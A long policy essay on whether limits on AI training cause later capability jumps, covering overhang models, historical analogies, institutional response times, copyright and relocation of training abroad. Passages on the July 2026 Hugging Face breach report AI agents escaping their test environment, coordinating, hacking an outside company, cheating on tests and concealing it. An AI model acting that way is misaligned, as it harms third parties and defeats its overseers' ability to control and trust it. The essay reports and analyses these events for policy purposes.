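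AI Impacts doubts that a cap on large training runs would speed up algorithmic progress by freeing people to work on it. It argues that people who scale up training can't easily switch to inventing algorithms, and that a developer that could have made much more algorithmic progress would presumably have been making it already. Some improvements also pay off only in larger models, so nobody would notice them under a cap.

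### Repeating the old path with fewer chips

Even a large stock of chips may not produce a jump when a limit is lifted. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its growing compute among customers, safety research and capability research (work on stronger models).

Suppose the developer starts with 100 units of compute and gives half of them, 50 units, to capability research. Compute quadruples in a year. If the developer waits a year before starting, it has 400 units, and one eighth of 400 is also 50. From then on its compute grows at the same rate as it would have a year earlier, so by keeping to one eighth it always has the same amount for capability research as it would have had at that stage of the original path. It therefore reaches every milestone exactly 12 months late. Gan calls this the replay identity:

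x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

Here x₀ is the original share of compute for capability research, G is the growth rate of compute, τ is the length of the delay, u is the time since the developer started, and K is the developer's total compute at a given date. In the example, seven eighths of the compute is left for safety research and customers.

In this example, the catch-up share is still 0 even though the stock of chips has quadrupled. But a developer with competitors would hardly choose to go from using half of its chips for capability research to using an eighth. Keeping it at an eighth after the pause would probably require a law.

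Gan also considers a developer that goes back to half. It then has 200 units for capability research, four times as many as at the same stage of the original path. In Gan's numerical scenario, research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so the developer starts out twice as fast as before. Gan's formula implies that, after the 12-month pause, the developer takes about 11 months to make progress that would have taken 18. It finishes roughly 5 months late instead of 12, recovering a little over half of the lost time. The recovery takes most of a year, and by the end the developer is only about a third faster than it would have been at that stage.

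These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Gan chose the square-root rule as an example and took the 18 months from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which also uses the figure as an example. The 18 months cover a period that hasn't started, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. The replay identity is algebra and holds for any growth rate, but it requires compute to keep growing during the pause, regardless of the law. If companies bought no chips that year, the developer would still need half of its compute to follow the old path, and it would have no additional chips to help it catch up.

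### What do different limits leave unused?

A cap on the size of training runs is the usual example of a policy that creates overhang. Other limits create less overhang, and some create almost none.

| Limit | What happens to the inputs | What can happen when the limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of a training run | Chips sit idle or do other work; methods improve | A large jump, which grows with each year of the cap |
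| Ban on all frontier training | Chips serve customers; data and some methods accumulate | A large jump, since the chips can return to training |
| Limit on building data centres | Developers have fewer working chips | Faster growth, but only after construction |
| Copyright limit on training text | The text stays where it is | A gain no larger than the loss the limit caused |
| Ban on release | Developers keep training | A jump in what the public can use |

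Chips that a cap keeps out of training can still be put to other uses. Under one proposal in AI Futures Project's list, a temporary pause would require companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. Companies would keep earning money, but they could also generate training data in advance, and their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models. This arrangement wastes less than leaving the chips idle, but it does little to prevent a jump, because companies could quickly switch the same chips to training once the pause ended. The revenue might even make a jump larger by giving companies the money and a reason to keep buying chips.

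A limit on building data centres works differently because it reduces the stock of computing hardware itself. After a repeal, companies would have to find sites, connect power and install equipment before they could train larger models. They could store chips in a warehouse until then, but few would want to because newer chips would soon make them obsolete. Chips that the Commerce Department approved for Chinese buyers have still not shipped. This shows how slowly hardware can arrive after a government lifts a restriction, although China's own policy may be part of the reason.

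Text is the easiest input to store, since websites and libraries keep it whether or not developers may copy it. But the gain from regaining access to it is limited. If a lack of text makes every model 7 points worse, a developer that regains the text improves its models by 7 points, whether the law lasted one year or five. A freeze on training would add as much as 15 points to the eventual jump for every year it lasted. Honouring opt-outs made no measurable difference to small models on general tests, so repealing a rule that required it would probably cause very little jump. Repealing a rule that allowed only openly licensed text would cause a larger one, and its size could grow over time if larger models needed text that developers didn't have.

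Developers could exceed this ceiling in one way, by inventing better training methods in response to a shortage of text that also worked well with ordinary text. Their models could then end up stronger than if the law had never existed. But that extra gain would come from the new methods, and developers would already have had part of it before the repeal.

Finished models accumulate during a ban on release. If a company spent two years improving a model it could not sell, its customers would see two years of progress on the day the ban ended, while its researchers would have seen that progress month by month. AI Impacts notes that developers may learn mostly from training and little from deployment, in which case a ban on deployment alone would hardly slow them.

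### Sudden and gradual endings

A cap might expire because the legislature fails to extend it, or end when developers meet a condition set in the law. A new government might repeal it, perhaps in alarm at a rival country's progress, or a court might strike it down. AI Impacts therefore recommends that lawmakers who set a cap plan for what comes after it, preferably safety audits of training runs or a cap that rises gradually.

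If available compute grows fourfold a year, developers will have enough after two years under a fixed cap for a training run 16 times as large as the cap allows. If the government then raised the cap eightfold a year instead of abolishing it, this ratio would halve each year and the cap would stop binding after four years. Training runs would grow eightfold a year during that time, twice the usual factor. If the cap had instead risen threefold a year from the start, the ratio after two years would be only about 1.8, and the cap would have slowed progress much less.

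A schedule for lifting a limit in stages doesn't help if a court or a frightened government abolishes the whole law at once. How companies expect a limit to end also affects how much they accumulate while it is in force. A company that knows a cap will expire in 18 months has good reason to keep ordering chips, while a company that believes the cap is permanent has much less reason to. A firm expiry date might therefore make the later jump larger, even if it could also make the cap easier to pass.

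The most alarming estimates of overhang concern a long pause that breaks down. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project proposed an international agreement to slow frontier AI. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the plan would pause software progress in about 2030, just before an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors), while letting compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It uses an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would go 25 times (5²) as fast as in 2030, so a process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would go about 600 times (5⁴) as fast, and the same process would take less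 than a day.

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the fivefold figure is a guess, and the calculation for 2040 applies it to a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. But the year would still shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040 under Gan's square-root rule, in which a tenfold increase in compute multiplies research speed by only about 3.2. Physical experiments, chip production and the time needed to train each model could make these periods considerably longer. The stronger objection is that the scenario requires the two governments to let the chips accumulate and then lose control of the agreement. A deal that also limited chip production would leave far fewer chips to release.

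### Has this happened with other technologies?

For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts searched 135 entries in a database of technologies' costs and output, and 21 case studies of technological progress, several hundred graphs in all. It looked for cases where steady growth was interrupted from outside (such as by a war or a ban) while an important input kept improving, and then rapidly returned to the old trend. It found no good example.

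The land speed record came closest to jumping after a limit was lifted. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other uses. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, but it didn't quite reach the pre-war trend before progress paused again. Hardly anyone was spending money on the record, and if it had mattered more, someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

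The capacity of optical cables fits the pattern better on a graph, but the cause was different. Capacity stalled and then rebounded to its old trend because the next generation of cable needed three technical changes to work together, while earlier generations had mostly needed one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. Neither case shows what happens when a government bans something and then lifts the ban.

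Prohibition in the United States lasted from 1920 to 1933. After repeal, Americans drank less than they had before the ban, even though American industry had become more efficient in the meantime and other countries had kept making alcohol. Those conditions might have been expected to make drink cheap and consumption heavy. But consumption is a poor measure of technological progress, and AI Impacts could not find comparable data on production costs.

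The recombinant DNA moratorium is a closer parallel to AI, because scientists paused a young technology out of concern for safety. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. The following year a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with strict guidelines but continued to prohibit certain experiments. Some of the guidelines were later loosened, but according to AI Impacts the rules are still stricter than they were before 1974. This case therefore does not meet one of the conditions for a jump, because the limit was only partly lifted.

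We can learn little about the catch-up share from the 1974 halt in genetic engineering. Genetic engineers did advance quickly in the following years, and by 1978 they had made human insulin in bacteria, but the field was too new in 1974 to have an earlier trend to compare this with. The halt also lasted less than a year, and nothing equivalent to a growing stock of chips built up during it.

AI Impacts suggests three reasons why rebounds are rare. Bans tend to last, because the coalition that passed one usually still exists when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it has become poorer. A ban also drives away investors and students, who may not return. And if a technology's developers buy a large share of its main input, a ban reduces the demand that pays for improvements in that input. Jet engines kept improving despite a ban in car racing because racers bought almost none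 of them, but AI developers buy a great many chips, so a ban on AI development could slow improvements in chips.

How far the last reason applies depends on what the law prohibits. If it stopped companies from both training and selling AI, demand for chips would collapse. If it stopped only large training runs, companies might keep buying chips to serve their customers, and the stock of chips would keep growing. A pause that protected the companies' revenue would therefore resemble the historical cases less than a complete ban would.

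The lack of a clear rebound in several hundred graphs is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Most of these technologies never had an outside interruption while their inputs kept improving, so they could not have shown a rebound. Probably only a handful of the cases are relevant, and one of them, the land speed record, did show something like a rebound. The search gives good reason to doubt that lifting a limit normally causes a jump, but much weaker reason to dismiss the possibility for a training cap that leaves chip sales untouched and then ends overnight.

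### OpenAI's position in 2026

In its 2023 statement, OpenAI said that developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, and that slowing down at critical moments would probably be important. Combined with the overhang argument, this amounts to moving quickly while chips are scarce and slowing down near the end.

One reader of the statement objected at the time, in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, that if AGI arrived soon, developers would still be spending far less on compute than they could, which would leave plenty of room for a rapid expansion. Others suspected that OpenAI was using the argument to justify what it wanted to do anyway. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* criticises Altman for seeking far more chip production after warning about a compute overhang, and its author later added that OpenAI had secured up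 to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. More chips don't create an overhang as long as developers use them for training as they arrive, but they do increase the stock that a later pause would leave unused.

OpenAI's leaders now put more weight on slowing down. On 6 September 2026, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and wanted governments to coordinate internationally. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

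Short pauses of this kind carry little risk of a jump. At 15 points a year, a month's pause would delay at most 1.25 points of progress, too little to notice on the index. The risk would grow if voluntary slowdowns lasted a year or more while companies kept receiving chips. Pachocki doesn't discuss this risk in his essay, but his proposal for mandatory safety standards would affect it. Each developer could scale up once it met the standard, so the limit would end at a different time for each company. It would still end suddenly for a company that had waited a long time with a growing stock of chips, unless the standard also restricted how much larger the next model could be.

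## Are sudden jumps harder for society to answer than steady progress?

Altman argued for a gradual transition partly because of chips and partly because it would give people time to understand what was happening and make rules for it. Legislators, judges, companies and the public mostly respond to systems they have already seen. A judge can't rule on a chatbot until someone sues over it, and a school usually rewrites its exam rules after pupils have started to cheat with chatbots. If the same progress happens in less time, more of it will be in use before anyone has responded.

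AI Impacts broadly accepts this argument. It expects smoother progress to help governments, standard-setters and auditors prepare, but it leaves open how much better two years of steady progress would be than two years without any followed by a jump. People can worry about jumps without objecting to progress. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most signatories of an open letter on pacing AI want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's critics want it to, and object only to an extreme acceleration beyond that.

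### The unanswered gap

A simple formula makes the argument easier to test. Let the response time, r, be how long an institution takes to adapt to a new system. The unanswered gap is capability now minus capability one response time ago:

G(t) = C(t) − C(t − r)

C(t) is the best score on Epoch AI's index at time t. The table continues the earlier example, in which scores normally rise by 15 points a year and a law freezes them for 12 months. The response time is six months, and "full catch-up" means that developers make up all the missed progress within three months of the freeze ending. The numbers are illustrative.

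| Months since the freeze began | Gap under steady progress | Gap with a freeze and full catch-up | Gap with a freeze and no catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 points | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 (freeze ends) | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 18.75 | 3.75 |
| 18 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 21 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Institutions finish adapting to the existing models halfway through the freeze. If developers fully catch up afterwards, the gap between AI capabilities and society's adaptation peaks at three times its normal size six months after the freeze ends. By then, developers have added 18 months' worth of progress, while society has adapted only to the frozen models. The gap peaks at 15 points if developers make up half of the lost progress, and it never exceeds 7.5 points if they make up none.

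Averaged over the 21 months, however, the gap with full catch-up is 7.5 points, the same as under steady progress, because the freeze only moves the gap from one period to another. A jump is therefore worse in this model only if a large gap does more harm than a smaller one that lasts longer, or if a gap is more dangerous when the models are stronger. Both seem likely. For example, a hospital whose defences are slightly out of date may stop most attacks, while one that is far behind may stop almost none.

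Jumps make the biggest relative difference to institutions that could otherwise nearly keep up. An institution that takes five years to respond already has a gap of 75 points under steady progress, and a freeze followed by full catch-up raises the peak gap to 90, only a fifth more.

### What could institutions do during a freeze?

The formula leaves out any preparation for a system before it exists. If institutions used the freeze to prepare for models up to 10 points stronger than any they had seen, the peak would fall from 22.5 points to 14.5. To keep it at 7.5, they would have to prepare for almost 19 points, which is everything developers add in the three months after the freeze.

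They could also use the time to learn to respond faster. If the response time fell from six months to three, the peak would still be 18.75 points, but the dangerous period, when the gap is above 7.5, would last about four months instead of nearly eight.

Some preparation doesn't require knowing much about the next model. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system guided the attacker towards the network that ran the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, told senators that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. If someone paid for the work, a year without stronger models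 would give these utilities a chance to catch up.

AI Impacts thinks society also needs widespread use of AI to prepare for stronger systems, though alarming demonstrations could partly substitute for that experience. During a freeze on training, people would keep learning from existing models but would learn less about later ones.

The director of Irreplaceable, a group campaigning to halt frontier development, told AP that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good laws (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Whether a year would be enough depends on how long Congress normally takes to write such laws.

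### How long do institutions take?

The table compares several responses to AI. Its last column converts each period into index points at 15 a year. That rate overstates how much models improved during the older cases, because progress was slower before 2024.

| Response | Start | Outcome | Time taken | Equivalent progress at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian regulator's order against ChatGPT | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Order, March 2023 | 4 months | 5 points |
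| Federal law on frontier safety | Draft bill, June 2026 | None by early December 2026 | 6 months so far | 7.5 points |
| *The New York Times*' suit against OpenAI | Filing, December 2023 | No fair-use ruling by early November 2026 | Almost 3 years so far | About 43 points |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement, August 2026 | 5 years 4 months | 80 points |
| *ROSS* | Filing, 2020 | Appeal ruling, 2026 | About 6 years | About 90 points |

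These figures can change considerably with the starting date. The European Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them later. The EU took three years and nine months from ChatGPT's release to reach enforcement, although developers of new models had to comply a year earlier.

Italy's regulator acted much faster than the others because it applied an existing law. Courts also apply existing law, but they take longer because each side can contest the evidence and then appeal.

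Congress has been slow even where members of both parties agree. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The rules for the most powerful models were in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which had not had a hearing. In early December, AP found no clear consensus on which proposals could become law.

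The wait for legislation could be much longer. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says many proposals may not pass before the 2028 election cycle because of the president's veto, the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and disagreements among Democrats. At that speed, a one-year freeze would be too short unless it came with a deadline or some other reason for legislators to hurry.

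States may respond sooner than Congress, but they also face delays. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew an AI safety bill earlier in 2026 and plans to try again in the next session. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes his objection to a proposed three-year federal block on some state laws: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Such a block would slow society's response if Congress failed to act during those years.

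Delay can also change how institutions respond. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, notes that the *Times* case went from its 1,082nd docket entry to its 1,266th in the first months of 2026, while Anthropic's annualised revenue more than doubled to nearly $20 billion. He argues that judges will find it hard to rule against training on copyrighted text once so much of the economy depends on it. If he is right, the unanswered gap understates the harm of delay, because institutions lose some of their options while they wait. A jump that brought rapid investment could remove those options sooner.

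Slow court decisions can also work against AI developers. Wilf-Townsend expects some health-care companies to avoid AI altogether until courts settle who is liable for its mistakes. He also mentions that Anthropic quickly won a preliminary injunction against the Department of Defense, which shows that courts can act fast when the procedure allows it. For AI policy, he suggests relying more on regulators, independent auditors and clear liability rules.

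### A jump without a repeal

Progress can also jump when no law has held it back. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best AI model scored 0.5% in the spring. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which calls the result a "noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models can do.

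Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had just been released from a legal limit on training. In September, an institution that takes six months to respond would still have been adapting to models that failed almost completely at these games.

The scoring method makes the rise look steeper than a count of solved games would. The score depends on the square of a model's efficiency, so a model that takes twice as many moves as a person earns a quarter of the credit. A model that solved every game but needed 14 times as many moves would score only about 0.5%. But this probably explains only a small part of the rise, since ARC Prize found that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

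The test setup also affects scores. Astra reached 99.9% when software kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A model may therefore have an ability for some time before a standard test detects it. People who rely on test results see an equally sudden jump whether the ability is new or only newly detected.

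Epoch AI's index rose roughly in line with its trend up to 1 September, so one skill can jump while the average across many tests rises steadily. Society often has to respond to particular skills, such as a model's ability to break into a bank's network. If that skill improves suddenly, a steady average won't help the bank much. ARC-AGI-3's games are far simpler than breaking into a network, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

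Avoiding legal limits would therefore not guarantee smooth progress. To judge how much a freeze adds to the risk of jumps, one should compare progress under a freeze with the uneven progress that happens without one, not with the straight line in the example.

### Do shocks produce action faster than time does?

Some politicians think institutions lack a reason to act on AI, whereas the unanswered gap assumes they lack time. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that Congress was waiting for documented harm, as it had with social media. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, but Congress did little about it, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). If Liccardo is right, legislators would waste much of the time a freeze gave them, while a frightening jump in capability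 might make them act.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of this view. According to Liu, METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it.

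The first political response came two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that two representatives introduced a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems on 23 July. The FRONTIER Act followed the same day, but *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) explains that it came from the draft published in June, so the attack can't have inspired most of its text. The sponsors of the shutdown bill had probably started before the disclosure too, since two days is very little time to write a bill.

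The attack did influence what legislators asked for next. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that by 24 August Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models and hold a committee vote in September. Other members cited the attack when they announced a bill on AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that even OpenAI called for mandatory national rules.

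No binding rules followed. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Johnson to cancel a recess so that the House could vote on safeguards. The Senate held a hearing on 30 September, ten weeks after the disclosure, but it ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Major AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with Trump that month. The shutdown bill was still in committee on 26 November.

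To keep the gap from exceeding 7.5 points in the example of full catch-up, institutions would have to respond within about five weeks, which is half the time Congress took to hold this hearing.

The political effects may still be growing. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the poll doesn't show how many voters were thinking of rogue agents rather than electricity bills. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties have since formed a caucus that will investigate AI failures quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. If the caucus works, the attack will have shortened the response to the next incident, even though it led to no law in the four and a half months after its disclosure.

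Shocks therefore help drive action, but so does earlier preparation. The attack drew far more attention than the Senate group's report had, but legislators responded partly with ideas they had prepared beforehand. A quiet period could be valuable for drafting laws and training staff, so that both are ready when a shock creates the will to use them. Relying on shocks alone would be reckless. At the hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "warning shots" and said people might not be so lucky next time.

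### Jumps that the public can't see

The Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so most people could not have used it or known how capable it was. The shutdown bill came after the breach but might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, while this breach began during a test of an unreleased model.

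Jumps inside a laboratory therefore need a different response from jumps in what the public can use. After a 12-month ban on releases that let companies keep training, customers with a six-month response time would again face a peak gap of 22.5 points, while regulators who had tested the unreleased models throughout would face a gap of 7.5. The ban would protect the public from new products for a year, but further experiments inside laboratories could still harm outside companies such as Hugging Face.

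Outsiders can respond to a jump inside a laboratory only if they hear about it. Senator Andy Kim worried at the September hearing that companies may never report many incidents involving agents. House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. This could help outsiders respond to failures sooner, but they could still miss a large improvement that caused no incident.

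Another approach is to limit how quickly an AI company's models may improve. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each company assess how fast it could safely advance with its current procedures, and promise not to go faster. This would address a sudden jump before the public or a legislature had to respond. But the proposal would release a company from its promise if keeping it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. In a close race, companies might use that exception often.

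## Does restraint in one country move progress to another?

A government that limits AI development, like a company that promises to slow down, has to worry that a less cautious rival may carry on. Progress could move abroad if developers relocate their work to a country with looser laws, or if foreign rivals catch up.

### Training on servers abroad

A developer can move its training to another country by renting computers there, without moving its offices or staff. The location of training decided much of *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, which licenses photographs, sued the British company Stability AI in London for copying millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. UK copyright law covers only copying done in the UK, so Getty had to show that some of the copying took place there.

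According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability did not deny copying the pictures but said it had done so outside the UK. Some of its staff worked in Britain, so Getty hoped to show that some copying had happened there too. But Stability's records were sparse, and Getty failed to follow up new leads properly before the trial. Stability's witnesses testified that all the training had run on cloud servers outside the UK, and that nobody had needed to download the training images to a British computer.

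Getty dropped the claim shortly before closing submissions. The High Court of Justice's judgment of 4 November 2025, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), records that Getty conceded there was no evidence of training in the UK. The judge, Joanna Smith, therefore did not rule on whether British law allows a developer to train on copyrighted pictures without permission. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) points out that the location of the computers was enough to defeat the claim, even though Stability is registered in the UK and had developers there.

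The case is good evidence that training abroad can work as a legal defence, but not that British copyright law drove the training abroad. Stability rented its machines from Amazon Web Services and may have chosen them for price or capacity. Most of the training took place in the United States, where Stability was still exposed to copyright claims. Getty sued it in California in August 2025 over the same training. The court refused to dismiss Getty's trademark claims in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Trademark Law Meets Generative AI*.

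### Laws that reach foreign training

Getty had a second argument in London that would have made relocation much less useful. British law forbids companies to import an "infringing copy" for business, which includes an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article. If so, a developer who trained a model like it abroad still could not bring it into Britain.

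Smith rejected this, reasoning that a model which has never stored or reproduced the pictures is not an infringing copy (Tobitt, *Publishers versus AI*, 2025). Getty appealed, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, 2026). If Getty wins, a developer that wants British customers to download its model will gain little by training abroad. A developer that keeps its model on foreign servers and answers British users over the internet might still avoid liability, because it may not be importing anything.

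The European Union has tried to close the same gap through the AI Act. The act's preamble says that any developer offering a general-purpose model in the EU should comply with the copyright duties, wherever it trained the model. The preamble is not binding in itself, but it guides how regulators and courts interpret the act.

According to Mint's *OpenAI Challenges Delhi High Court Ruling On India’s Copyright Law* (2026), the Delhi High Court held in July 2026 that Indian copyright law applies to OpenAI's training on foreign servers, because the company had accessed a news agency's material from within India. In the same interim order, the court found that the training was probably lawful as fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use. OpenAI appealed the ruling on foreign servers in November, and a hearing was set for 5 December.

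AI developers based outside the United States can still be sued in American courts. Fourteen publishers are suing Cohere, a Canadian company, in New York because its model allegedly reproduces their articles. Tobitt reports that in November 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case.

These laws mostly work by threatening a developer's access to customers, so they have much less effect on a company that trains a model abroad and uses it only for its own research.

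### What Japan and Singapore allow

Japan changed its Copyright Act in 2018 to permit copying for data analysis and other purposes that don't involve enjoying the ideas or feelings a work expresses. The exception in Article 30-4 covers commercial developers, and copyright owners have no general right to opt out. It doesn't apply if copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests, as when a developer copies a database that its owner sells for data analysis.

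Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 has an exception for "computational data analysis", which expressly includes using works to improve a computer program. The exception covers commercial use, and contracts can't override it. But the developer must have lawful access to the work, so it can't get around a paywall, and it can't use the copies for anything else. It also can't copy from a site that it knows flagrantly infringes copyright.

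Anthropic would have gained little from collecting its pirated library in Singapore, because Singapore's copyright exception wouldn't have covered those books either. Moving would help more if American courts began to require licences for training itself. A developer could then copy public web pages in Singapore or Japan without asking each owner, although it might still be sued over what its model writes.

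A compute cap would give developers a stronger reason to leave than copyright does, because they couldn't pay a fee and continue. But it would be harder to escape, because a developer would need a large supply of chips abroad, and most of the world's AI supercomputers are in the United States. The US government also controls exports of advanced chips and could refuse to let a company rebuild its data centres elsewhere.

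### Do copyright suits endanger the American lead?

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology policy think tank, argued in The Republic that copyright suits are an "existential threat" to America's position in AI. It expects that a loss in court would bring ruinous damages and drive developers to countries with friendlier laws, leaving an opening for Chinese companies that worry less about data.

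Hwang and Levine (2025), in *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States’s Greatest Hurdle*, make a similar case on the legal website Lawfare. They add that the Chinese government is building up supplies of training data, while American public data is scattered and often unusable. They think licensing every work would be practically impossible even for the largest companies, and they want Congress or the courts to declare training on public data lawful. Levine works at FAI, so the two articles aren't independent support for the argument.

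The predictions about damages look much too high so far. FAI warns that *The New York Times* could win more than $2.4 trillion, which is about 16 million alleged infringements multiplied by the statutory maximum of $150,000. At the roughly $3,000 per work that Anthropic paid in its settlement, the same claim would come to $49 billion. That loss would hurt even OpenAI, but it is a fiftieth of FAI's figure.

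No frontier developer has left the United States because of these suits either. Hwang and Levine published their article a few days after two California judges found training to be fair use, but they treat both cases as undecided. The risk they describe hasn't gone away. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) notes that trial courts are still working out how fair use applies to generative AI, and the experiments with small models suggest that a strict licensing rule could make models considerably less capable.

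The comparison with China is the better part of the argument, though China differs more in enforcement than in its written rules. Hwang and Levine explain that China's 2023 rules for AI services require developers to respect copyright. They don't cover models that are unavailable to the Chinese public or used for research and industry. DeepSeek nevertheless reported training a public model on books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. Hwang and Levine take this as a sign that the Chinese government cares more about political speech than about copyright.

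This is only one example, and American developers used pirate libraries too, but they paid more for doing so. Chinese courts do sometimes enforce copyright against AI companies, but in a well-known February 2024 case, the Guangzhou Internet Court awarded only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) against a service that generated pictures of the superhero Ultraman.

A strict American licensing rule would probably burden American developers more than Chinese ones. Whether the United States would then lose its lead depends on how much Chinese developers could achieve if American progress slowed, since they learn a lot from American models and methods.

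### Catching up with a halted leader

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how a follower catches up with a leader. This working paper by one economist uses assumed parameters, so its results are not forecasts. It covers the same future period as Gan's model of development deadlines. That period lasts 18 months if development runs at full speed, and it ends with AI that outperforms top human experts.

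In the model, the follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Published methods and distillation are two likely routes. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so it becomes weaker as the follower gets closer:

follower's monthly progress = a + δG

Here a is the follower's own research, G is the gap and δ is the fraction that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops completely and a stays constant, the follower draws level after T months:

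T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Suppose a follower is 100 units behind the leader and advances 16.7 units a month, 3.3 from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. At a steady speed, it would cover the gap in six months. When the leader stops, the follower slows down as it catches up, because it has less left to learn from the leader. The gap shrinks to 59 units after three months, 31 after six and 13 after nine. The follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, and by then it is advancing at about a fifth of its original speed.

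Gan's main version also lets research speed up over time. It assumes that the follower lags by six months, which is close to the measured gap between Chinese and American models, and that it would catch a halted leader in 12 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. Together, these assumptions imply that the follower draws 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. Nobody has measured the 12-month catch-up time or the 81% share. In the simpler version, a four-month lag would imply a diffusion share of 94%, and an eight-month lag would imply 58%.

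How long a country could safely pause alone depends heavily on how much of a follower's progress comes from its own research. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch a halted leader in six months.

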